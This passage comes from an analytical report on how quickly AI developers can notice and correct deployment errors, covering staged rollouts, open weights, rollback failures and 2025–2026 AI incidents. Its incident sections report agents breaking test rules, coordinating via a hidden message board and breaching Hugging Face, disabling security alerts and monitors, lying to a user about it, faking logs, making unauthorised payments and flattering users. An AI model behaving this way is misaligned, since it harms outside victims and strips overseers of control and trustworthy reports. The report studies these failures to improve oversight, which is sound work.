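Partial limits are useful because a developer rarely understands a problem when it first notices it. In the invented release, correcting a mistake took four days. Suppose the developer takes two days to notice the break-ins and two more to decide what to do and withdraw the model. If it cuts use to 5% as soon as it notices, it should expect about 1.05 break-ins instead of 2. The largest tolerable *k* then rises from 10 to about 19, compared with 20 for an immediate shutdown.

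Staff will probably need less evidence to limit access temporarily than to shut the model down, because a mistaken limit does less harm. But the limit works well only if the criminals aren't among the users who keep access. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company cuts off even its approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts.

Another scenario is about who has the authority to shut a model down. Between one and two in the morning, a model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. An automatic rule suspends most access once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By five o'clock, the security team works out that a hack has occurred. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down without asking anyone.

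The automatic rule is weaker than it looks because users see only a tenth of the strange answers in this scenario. Complaints would reach 3% only when about 30% of all answers had gone wrong, so a threshold based on complaints has to allow for unreported faults.

O'Brien and colleagues also recommend changes to contracts. A promise of minimum uptime could pressure a developer to restore a dangerous model, so the contract should allow for emergencies. Customers in areas like energy or emergency services should have a fallback ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

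Even with all this in place, developers have reasons to hesitate. Withdrawing a model costs them revenue and may send customers to a less careful competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either model by then. A company would find it much harder to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses had built into their products, which is another example of the Collingridge dilemma.

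AI companies have since made some commitments of this kind. METR (2025) lists conditions for halting deployment among the common elements of their safety policies. Companies promise to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready. The promise doesn't cover a model that only behaves worse than expected, and it doesn't specify how quickly deployment must stop.

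Anthropic's policy of October 2024 was more specific. If a deployed model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide, and temporary measures weren't enough, the company would withdraw the model and substitute one below the danger threshold. Even under that wording, which is no longer in force, the substitution depended on having a suitable model that customers could use.

### Customers who can't or won't switch

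OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that OpenAI restored it only for paying subscribers, and that some people had grown attached to its "complacent, people-pleasing communication style". OpenAI (2026) explained that some users needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model.

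OpenAI removed GPT-4o for reasons other than a safety emergency, so the episode doesn't show that the company would restore a model it considered dangerous. But it does show that pressure to restore a model can build within a day, possibly before the developer has finished investigating a fault. Users may also like the fault. If a model is withdrawn because it flatters people, those who enjoy the flattery are unlikely to welcome the decision.

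The second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o went more smoothly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then OpenAI had released two further models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though with hundreds of millions of users that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

Outside developers kept access for longer. *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that the first version of GPT-4o was among the models due to be shut off on 23 October. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirms that OpenAI shut off older models that day and that customers had to switch. The remaining versions of GPT-4o are due to follow on 14 January 2027, about 17 months after the model was first removed from ChatGPT.

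OpenAI could presumably act much faster in an emergency, but its customers might not be able to. The October shutdown also ended versions that customers had trained further for their own use, and replacing one means training and testing again. Some customers may not even know which model they depend on. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that a plugin on their site may be running on GPT-4o mini. For planned changes, OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that large customers can turn on certain older models for a limited transition period.

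Some users are still campaigning for GPT-4o's return. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, describes a proposal from 7 October that OpenAI publish the trained model so that people could run it themselves. This would give those users the model back, but OpenAI could never withdraw it again.

### Weights that anyone can download

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gave up the ability to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro when it published the model's weights in November 2026. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. The developer also can't ban users, cap their requests or repair the safeguards on those copies. O'Brien and colleagues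 therefore exclude such models from their framework.

Publishing the weights changes the calculation of *k*. Suppose the developer in the invented release published its model, and people used it at the same rate for two years until a better one replaced it. At one break-in every two days, the developer should expect 365 break-ins. The tolerable *k* would be about 0.05, so the release would be survivable only if the developer had overestimated the risk at least 18-fold.

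A developer of open models therefore has to remove as much danger as it can before publication. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains how Moonshot tried to do this. The company noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

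Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained with the security material left in succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the published version and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Removing the material canceled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, probably because writing an attack relies heavily on the general coding skill that Moonshot wanted to keep. Anyone with the weights could also train the model on security material again.

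Moonshot argues that the release adds little to what people can already do. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company tries not to publish any model that would be better at hacking than everything already available. Moonshot ranks K3.1 Pro below closed models that have been public for at least three months. An open model from DeepSeek also scored higher on the same test, at 85.7%. Moonshot adds that defenders can use open models to check old software that rarely gets a security review.

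This argument is reasonable when a new open model is compared with existing open ones, but less convincing when the comparison is with closed models. A criminal who uses a closed model has to get past its refusals and monitoring, and the developer can close the account. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in tests by the British and American governments, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. Also, if every developer compares its model only with those already available, the total danger can keep growing even though no single release adds much.

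Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers for about 12 days before it published the weights, and until then it could still have decided not to publish them. This was a kind of staged rollout, but publishing weights is permanent, so it should require much stronger evidence than a step the developer can reverse.

Some control remains after publication because few people own enough hardware to run a very large model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Most users will have to rent computers or go through a company that does. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could help identify and shut down harmful uses of a model even when its weights are public. This might stop many ordinary criminals, but not a government or a wealthy group with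 its own machines.

### Knight Capital's rollback

Even when a developer has an earlier version, restoring it can make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012.

Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one. That server still contained a function Knight no longer used, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated that function. When the market opened, orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server, which kept sending out trades even after it had filled an order.

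Knight's staff couldn't tell where the fault was, so they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old function. Orders carrying the signal kept arriving, and all eight servers were now making unwanted trades.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. O'Brien and colleagues cite an early estimate that the loss was $440 million. The commission later put it above $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

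The rollback failed because Knight restored the old software without changing the orders it received. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by restoring an earlier model without changing anything around it. The older model might misread notes the newer one had saved in a shared memory. It might also inherit access to tools the developer had allowed only because the newer model was harder to misuse.

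Lonkar's proposed recovery package addresses this well by including the earlier configuration along with the matching tool versions, the settings that direct requests, and the steps for converting saved memory back to its old form. Knight could also have limited its losses by stopping all eight servers before trying to repair anything. A developer that doesn't understand a fault should usually stop the model before trying to fix it, unless stopping it would be dangerous.

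### CrowdStrike's quick withdrawal

CrowdStrike, an American security company, quickly withdrew a faulty update on 19 July 2024, but that did little for the computers that had already crashed. Its software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company had sent out the update at 04:09 UTC to help the software recognize new attacks. Instead, it made the software try to read a 21st input when there were only 20, and Windows crashed.

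CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but Microsoft estimates that 8.5 million had already crashed. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download a fix, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. Computers with encrypted disks often needed a recovery key as well. Ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights because of the outage.

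A correction time of 78 minutes would be excellent for a frontier model. It wasn't enough here because the update did its damage within seconds and the withdrawal couldn't reach the damaged machines. CrowdStrike had also sent the update to all its customers at once. If it had started with a random 1% of their computers and waited an hour, it might have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

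Customers who had chosen to stay on an older version of the software received the faulty update anyway, because that choice didn't cover this type of update. AI customers may also be less protected than they think. A company can ask to stay on one version of a model, but the developer may still change the filters or hidden instructions around it.

AI agents can leave the same kind of damage behind. A developer can switch off a coding agent for everyone in minutes, but if the agent has put a subtle fault into the code of 10,000 companies, each company still has to find and repair the fault in its own code. Stopping an agent mid-job can also leave a database half converted or a payment half recorded.

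### Checking whether an action can be undone

If a withdrawal can't reverse what agents have done, the developer can try to stop them from taking irreversible actions in the first place. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, propose a way to do this for agents that repair online services. Their system, GuardedAct, treats each repair that an AI model suggests as untrusted. It first tries the repair in a simulated copy of the service and estimates the "blast radius", which is how much of the service the repair would disrupt. It then calculates a score called rollback confidence:

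rollback confidence = 1 − relative blast radius × (1 − reversibility)

The relative blast radius compares the repair with the most disruptive option under consideration, which counts as 1. Cai and colleagues set reversibility for each type of repair using 30 records of past recoveries. If the score is at least 0.6, GuardedAct carries out the repair. Otherwise a person has to review it.

The formula implies a limit on the relative blast radius for each type of repair:

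| Type of repair | Reversibility | Largest relative blast radius allowed without review |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Redirect traffic | 0.30 | 57% |
| Move work off a service | 0.20 | 50% |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 44% |

Cai and colleagues caused five kinds of fault in a test application, 100 times each. When an AI model carried out its repairs directly, the application recovered in 64% of trials, and the repairs damaged 25.6% of the services that had been working. With GuardedAct, recovery rose to 87.4% and damage fell to 5.2%. GuardedAct's simulation added about eight seconds per action, and people had to review 35% of actions. A stricter threshold of 0.9 reduced damage to below 2%, but people had to review 80% of actions and recovery fell to 65%.

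These are good results for a small test, but the first row of the table is worrying. Restoring an earlier configuration always passes, even if the simulation predicts that it would do more damage than any other option. A rollback like Knight Capital's would therefore have gone ahead without review. The score also depends on the alternatives, so if every possible repair is dangerous, the least dangerous one can still pass.

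Cai and colleagues tested only five types of repair on one application, and a general-purpose agent can take many more kinds of action. It may also be hard to tell from an action's type whether anyone can undo it. An email about lunch is harmless, but an email that sends customer records to a stranger cannot be undone. A developer could still roughly sort an agent's tools, letting the agent read files freely, edit them only with a backup, and send money only after a person approves. That would probably do more to prevent lasting harm than a faster shutdown would.

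Even with GuardedAct's checks, rollback sometimes failed. GuardedAct reversed 90% of failed repairs, compared with 55% when the model acted directly.

### What to test before relying on rollback

Lonkar argues that rollback should be a tested recovery procedure rather than an informal instruction. The cases above suggest at least five tests:

1. Start an unannounced drill at night, and time it from the first alarm until the last copy of the model stops, including copies on partners' servers.
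2. Repeat the safety tests on the earlier version with the current tools, instructions and saved memory, since Knight's old software failed because of what surrounded it.
3. Send a large share of real traffic to the earlier version to find out whether it can cope.
4. Ask the most dependent customers to use their fallback for an hour.
5. Let agents work in a copy of a customer's system, stop them halfway through, and count what the staff can't restore.

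The fourth test will be unpopular, because customers pay for the newer model and some of their products may break without it. But a developer that finds an hour-long test too disruptive shouldn't assume that it could withdraw the model for weeks in an emergency.

A developer should also allow for a rollback that fails. Suppose rollback works nine times in ten, and correction takes four days when it works and 28 days when it doesn't. The average is 6.4 days, which gives a *k* of about 6 for the invented release, but *k* is only about 1.4 when rollback fails. If people couldn't bear the harm in that case, the developer should plan for 28 days.

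Drills can shorten only part of the correction time. In the hypothetical release, the developer took two days to notice the break-ins, so even an instant, flawless withdrawal would leave *k* at 20. To survive a larger error, the developer would have to notice the harm sooner or give fewer people access.

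## What do past AI incidents show about noticing and correcting errors?

In the invented release, the developer took two days to notice the break-ins and two more to act. Real developers have sometimes responded about that quickly, but they have also taken months to find out what their models had done. In the best-documented case, they saw early signs of trouble and let the work continue.

The table covers seven incidents from 2025 and 2026. "Unknown" marks a detail that none of the accounts cited below gives.

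| Incident | Began | Who recognized it, and when | Exposure ended | People or systems exposed | Harm that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | OpenAI, by 27 April | About 29 April 2025 | ChatGPT users, number unknown | Unknown |
| Grok's failure | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Quality faults in Anthropic's models | August 2025 | Unknown | September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
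| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | Unknown, but the government learned of it in September | Unknown | Unknown | Minor direct effects, according to the prime minister |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | 13 July at Hugging Face; OpenAI shut down the last related model on 29 July | Hugging Face's systems; four accounts on four online services | Copied code and data |
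| Agent switches off security alerts | 3 October 2026 | OpenAI, date unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's internal work | Unknown |
| Agent removes its monitor | By 6 October 2026 | OpenAI, 6 October | Unknown | OpenAI's internal work | Unknown |

The rows for Anthropic and for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, give dates only to the month. That is too imprecise to measure how long a correction took, so these rows show little more than that OpenAI isn't the only company with such failures. Most of the table covers OpenAI, partly because it publishes reports on what went wrong.

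To calculate *k* from past incidents, a developer would need the number of sessions, the correction time and the lasting harm, but no row gives reliable figures for all three.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI changed how GPT-4o used feedback, memory and recent information. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

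Each change had looked good by itself, and OpenAI's early view was that the combination caused the problem. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new reward probably weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

OpenAI had some warning before the launch. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the new version in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". None of them named sycophancy as a problem, but some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior felt slightly off.

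The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than a vague unease about the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a small staged rollout, and it failed for a reason that a longer trial wouldn't have fixed. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the model's training, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well on them. The overoptimistic evaluator in Lonkar's simulation had the same problem.

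OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' unease may have been more reasonable than it looks. Testers may say that a model feels slightly off before many launches that turn out fine, which would make their unease weak evidence. It was a strong signal only if they rarely say this, and OpenAI hasn't published how often they do.

The rollout started on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched users' reactions over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

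The correction therefore took about five days, including roughly three to notice the fault. Conditions were close to ideal, because OpenAI ran every copy of the model, had an earlier version ready, and faced a fault that anyone could see by chatting with the model. A developer should be reluctant to plan on much less than five days for a fault that is harder to see. The quick change on Sunday night also supports using partial measures, since it helped users a day or more before the rollback was complete.

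OpenAI doesn't say how many people used the flattering version or what happened to them. If anyone had already quit a job or ended a friendship with the model's encouragement, the rollback couldn't help them.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and planned a trial phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback. It also promised to block launches over bad behavior even if the evidence was hard to quantify. About 17 months later, it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behavior, though in that case it had test results as evidence.

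### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test in July 2026. The model mainly responsible had not yet been released to the public, so a careful launch decision would have come too late to prevent the attack.

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work alone and stay off the internet.

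Agents had been breaking both rules for weeks in earlier training and testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first left a note for other agents on 12 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team saw an agent both leaving notes and accessing the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that such signals should have triggered an earlier response.

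On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff investigated, traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents kept going until the service crashed on 4 July. This time the responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the credentials the agents had been using. But the leaders of the response didn't realize that agents had been cooperating, or understand why that mattered. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

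The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, a Saturday. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of the company's systems to controlling several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's data-processing servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials and some internal data. They had also put some private test data in a public dataset.

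Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that its AI-assisted monitoring had detected an intrusion by connecting several suspicious signals. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials, but it did not yet know which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer wondering whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity inside their research systems, and about five and a half hours later they began stopping the test. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

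Switching everything off took longer. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every job that used that family of research models. They then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. A developer that assumes it can stop a model in minutes should allow for copies it has forgotten.

The harm was fairly small for an attack of this size. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets, though it advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Fortune (2026) reports that the models broke into four accounts on four online services. Replacing stolen credentials makes them useless, but the copied code is a lasting harm. Hugging Face can ask OpenAI to delete its copies, though it couldn't expect a criminal to do the same.

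Safeguards on other AI models also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to use commercial models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own servers. This helped shorten the correction time, since the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

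### When did the clock start?

The correction time for this attack depends heavily on what counts as the start of the harm:

| Start of the clock | Time until OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July |
|---|---|
| 12 May: an agent leaves the first note for others | 68 days |
| 26 May: agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices around this time | 54 days |
| 27 June: staff investigate an alert and let the run continue | 22 days |
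| 11 July: the break-in at Hugging Face begins | 8 days |
| 19 July: the alert that finally leads to a shutdown | About 5.5 hours |

A developer could put the correction time at eight days or 54, depending on which harm it counts from. Eight days may seem natural because Hugging Face was the main victim. The 54-day count starts on 26 May, when agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. This was arguably a harm too, though OpenAI has no evidence that it led to the July attack. Since the tolerable *k* is inversely proportional to the correction time, a developer that counted from 26 May would have less than a sixth of the room for error that the eight-day figure allows.

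A developer could also get the figure badly wrong in the other direction. Hugging Face's systems were under attack for only about two days, but that was partly luck. METR, which investigated the incident, found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and it doesn't know why so many ended then. If those runs had continued for another week, Hugging Face might have found it much harder to remove the agents.

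Most of the delay came from people misjudging what they saw. The team that noticed the agents in May didn't get the message to anyone who treated it as urgent. The staff on call in June understood roughly what was happening but thought it could continue. In July the responders repaired the software but didn't address the agents' behavior, presumably because they saw a security fault rather than a problem with the model. Agreeing beforehand on which behavior is serious enough to stop a test would have helped more than better detection.

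OpenAI has since changed its rules. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behavior, and for the most severe alerts it expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement because staff are now expected to pause when they are unsure about a severe alert. But the June alert wasn't false, and the responders knew it was about agents in a test. The new rule would have led them to pause the test only if OpenAI had also told them that unauthorized cooperation between agents is a reason to stop. The company is now writing a list of behaviors that require escalation, and it includes this one.

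OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had used the incident to improve how well its monitors catch this kind of behavior, and they may still miss future failures of a different kind.

On 19 July, the five and a half hours between the alert and the start of the shutdown were enough for agents to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that OpenAI had stored for its research systems. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A response within an afternoon would be good against a human intruder, but agents that can take over a company's servers in half a day leave much less time to respond.

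OpenAI did better with the long-running model whose internal use it paused after unexpected failures. It published its account on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face. People were using that model for their own work when it misbehaved, so they were probably watching it more closely than anyone was watching thousands of automated test runs.

### What METR could check

Nearly everything known about the early warnings comes from OpenAI. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

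The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected. They told OpenAI that this set was too incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a broader one for the third visit. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board that week.

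Their access had other limits:

- They couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers too.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for the data they wanted.
- OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR states that it removed nothing important without the report noting it.

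The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it. Around 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked during the incident. The fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it may have missed more skillful ones.

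METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which is the most important limit on what it can show about correction times. Its scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. METR can therefore support OpenAI's account of the attack itself, but not the account of what staff noticed in May, decided in June or did on 19 July.

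OpenAI's account is still fairly credible, because a company trying to hide its mistakes would be unlikely to disclose that its staff had looked into the agents' activity two weeks before the break-in and let it continue. Hugging Face's disclosure independently places the intrusion in the same few days. But OpenAI chose which warnings to describe, and an outsider can't tell whether there were others.

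METR wants companies to keep inviting outside investigators, and it admits that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its conclusions.

### Cases that came to light months later

The Hugging Face attack was discovered within days because the victim noticed it. In many other cases, no victim noticed. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 cases on OpenAI's public list by 16 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

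All four cases that OpenAI added that week dated from June, and it hadn't known about three of them until August or September. In one, an agent made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it permission to use. OpenAI found out in September, at least 67 days later. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and the AI model grading its work marked some of the resulting answers as correct. As Forlini notes, this matters for training as well as detection, since a grader that misses a violation may reward it and make it more likely.

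The people affected by an error may have to wait even longer to learn of it. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Before September, the government couldn't look for damage or close the gap. The delay may have been in noticing the breach, reporting it, or both.

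OpenAI seems to have noticed two cases in October more quickly. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team during a repair job on 3 October. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a program's monitor while moving the program to a new system. That agent then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October.

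The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol in the first case and GPT-6 Astra in the second. Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring and treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it. ABC News reports that OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" for this.

A delay of days is much better than one of months, as one would hope after OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the summer. But the company hasn't said when normal monitoring resumed in either case, so outsiders can't calculate a correction time. The Korea Times also mentions several other cases in which agents started software with monitoring turned off, and records that depend on monitoring will be least complete for such cases.

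### Nineteen cases or tens of thousands?

OpenAI's list of misalignment reports is voluntary. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains that the company started it on 16 September with six reports from the previous six months. A month later the number had more than tripled, mostly because OpenAI was adding older cases, so the increase has little to do with how the models were behaving at the time.

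The list also covers only a small part of what companies are investigating. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources, who expected it to grow.

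The gap between the two figures shows how much an incident count depends on the definition of an incident. A regulator who asked two companies for their number of incidents could get 19 from one and 19,000 from the other, even if their models behaved identically. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI has published one case in a thousand and hidden the rest, because the larger figure covers more than one company and includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behavior. Most of the cases aren't known to have harmed anybody.

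Neither figure comes with a total number of runs or uses, so neither gives an error rate. Mills reports that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If there were 20,000 incidents, the rate would be 5% over 400,000 runs but 0.05% over 40 million. Counting ordinary use by customers would make the total far larger. The table also can't show how often updates go wrong, because it includes one update that OpenAI had to withdraw within days but not the many that caused no trouble.

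Some published figures do have a denominator. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment. But the model couldn't complete the task without escaping, so the figure doesn't apply to normal work.

Another difficulty with rates is deciding what to count, as the Hugging Face attack shows. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to it, and about 700 joined in. If there were 50,000 agents, 1.4% of them attacked. But the agents recruited and instructed each other, so they didn't make 700 separate decisions, and the attack could equally count as one incident in one experiment. Neither count would help a developer predict how many agents would join the next attack.

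### Faults that nobody has found yet

Averages of past correction times tend to be too short, because a fault enters the record only after someone finds it. Suppose half of all faults take a week to find and half take six months. A developer that looks back after three months sees only the quick half and concludes that it finds its faults in about a week. OpenAI's list from October can't include a September fault found in December.

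This also makes it hard to interpret the cluster of cases in May and June. The models OpenAI was training then may have behaved unusually badly. Or the company may have searched those months more thoroughly after the Hugging Face attack, and might find as many cases in other months if it looked as hard.

Near misses are even less likely to be reported. When an agent tries to break into a company and fails, there is no victim to complain, and the developer may see no reason to write it up. In late May, agents with unauthorized internet access were using an improvised message board, and on 27 June there was an alert. Both were near misses, and the public knows about them only because an attack followed and OpenAI investigated its causes. If the agents had run out of time on 10 July, those warnings would probably have stayed inside the company.

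That is a pity, because near misses are more common than disasters, and each one tests whether staff notice a problem and stop it. A record of a hundred near misses, showing how long each lasted from the first sign to the end, would help a developer estimate correction time better than the seven incidents in the table do. OpenAI's list is a start, since it includes cases that did little or no damage.

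### What survival can't show

The companies and people in the table survived, and Mills reports that some at OpenAI see the Hugging Face attack as a one-off. They point to the company's improved controls and to the unusual test, which used an unreleased model. There is some evidence for this view. Two months later, after OpenAI had uncovered many more incidents, its chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the attack the most severe they had seen.

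Past incidents are weak evidence of how bad future ones could be. Suppose that future incidents are similar to past ones, so that the worst of them all is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. The chance that the next incident is worse than all 19 on OpenAI's list is then 1 in 20, and the chance that at least one of the next 19 is worse than all of those is one-half. These probabilities are the same whether incidents are usually trivial or usually serious, and they don't indicate how much worse the new worst incident would be.

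Future incidents may not be similar. Better monitoring should make them less severe, but more capable models, with more copies running and more valuable systems within reach, should make them more severe. Nineteen cases, most of them from two months of one company's testing, aren't enough to show which effect is stronger.

Surviving past errors is also little evidence that errors of a different size or kind would be survivable. Hugging Face survived because it could rebuild its servers, replace its credentials and tolerate the loss of some private code. If the agents had gone looking for answers in a hospital's network and disrupted its equipment for the same eight days, patients might have died before OpenAI knew its agents were there.

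## Which errors could not be corrected?

Planning for survivable errors works only if the people who made a mistake can still notice and correct it. A four-day correction time is no help if those people are dead, have lost control of their own computers or don't know anything is wrong.

Errors might be impossible to correct for at least four reasons. One disaster might be permanent, or a fault might never become apparent. A single cause might defeat every safeguard at once. Harm might also build up over many releases, none of which looks like a mistake.

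### A disaster that ends the learning

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People manage most dangers by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argued that this can't work for existential risks, because humanity wouldn't get another chance after the first failure.

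The formula for *k* leads to the same conclusion. People couldn't bear even one such disaster, so *B* is zero, and *k* is therefore zero however quickly the developer can withdraw the model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument about AI with the phrase "first critical try". Someone may eventually run an AI system capable of killing everyone. If that system has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to retrain it and try again.

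Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this with launching a space probe. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had prepared for such trouble by letting it receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact.

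Many faults could be corrected over the radio link, but a fault in the link itself was permanent. An AI developer's monitoring and shutdown systems have the same weakness. OpenAI's agents have already switched off alerts and removed a monitor during routine work.

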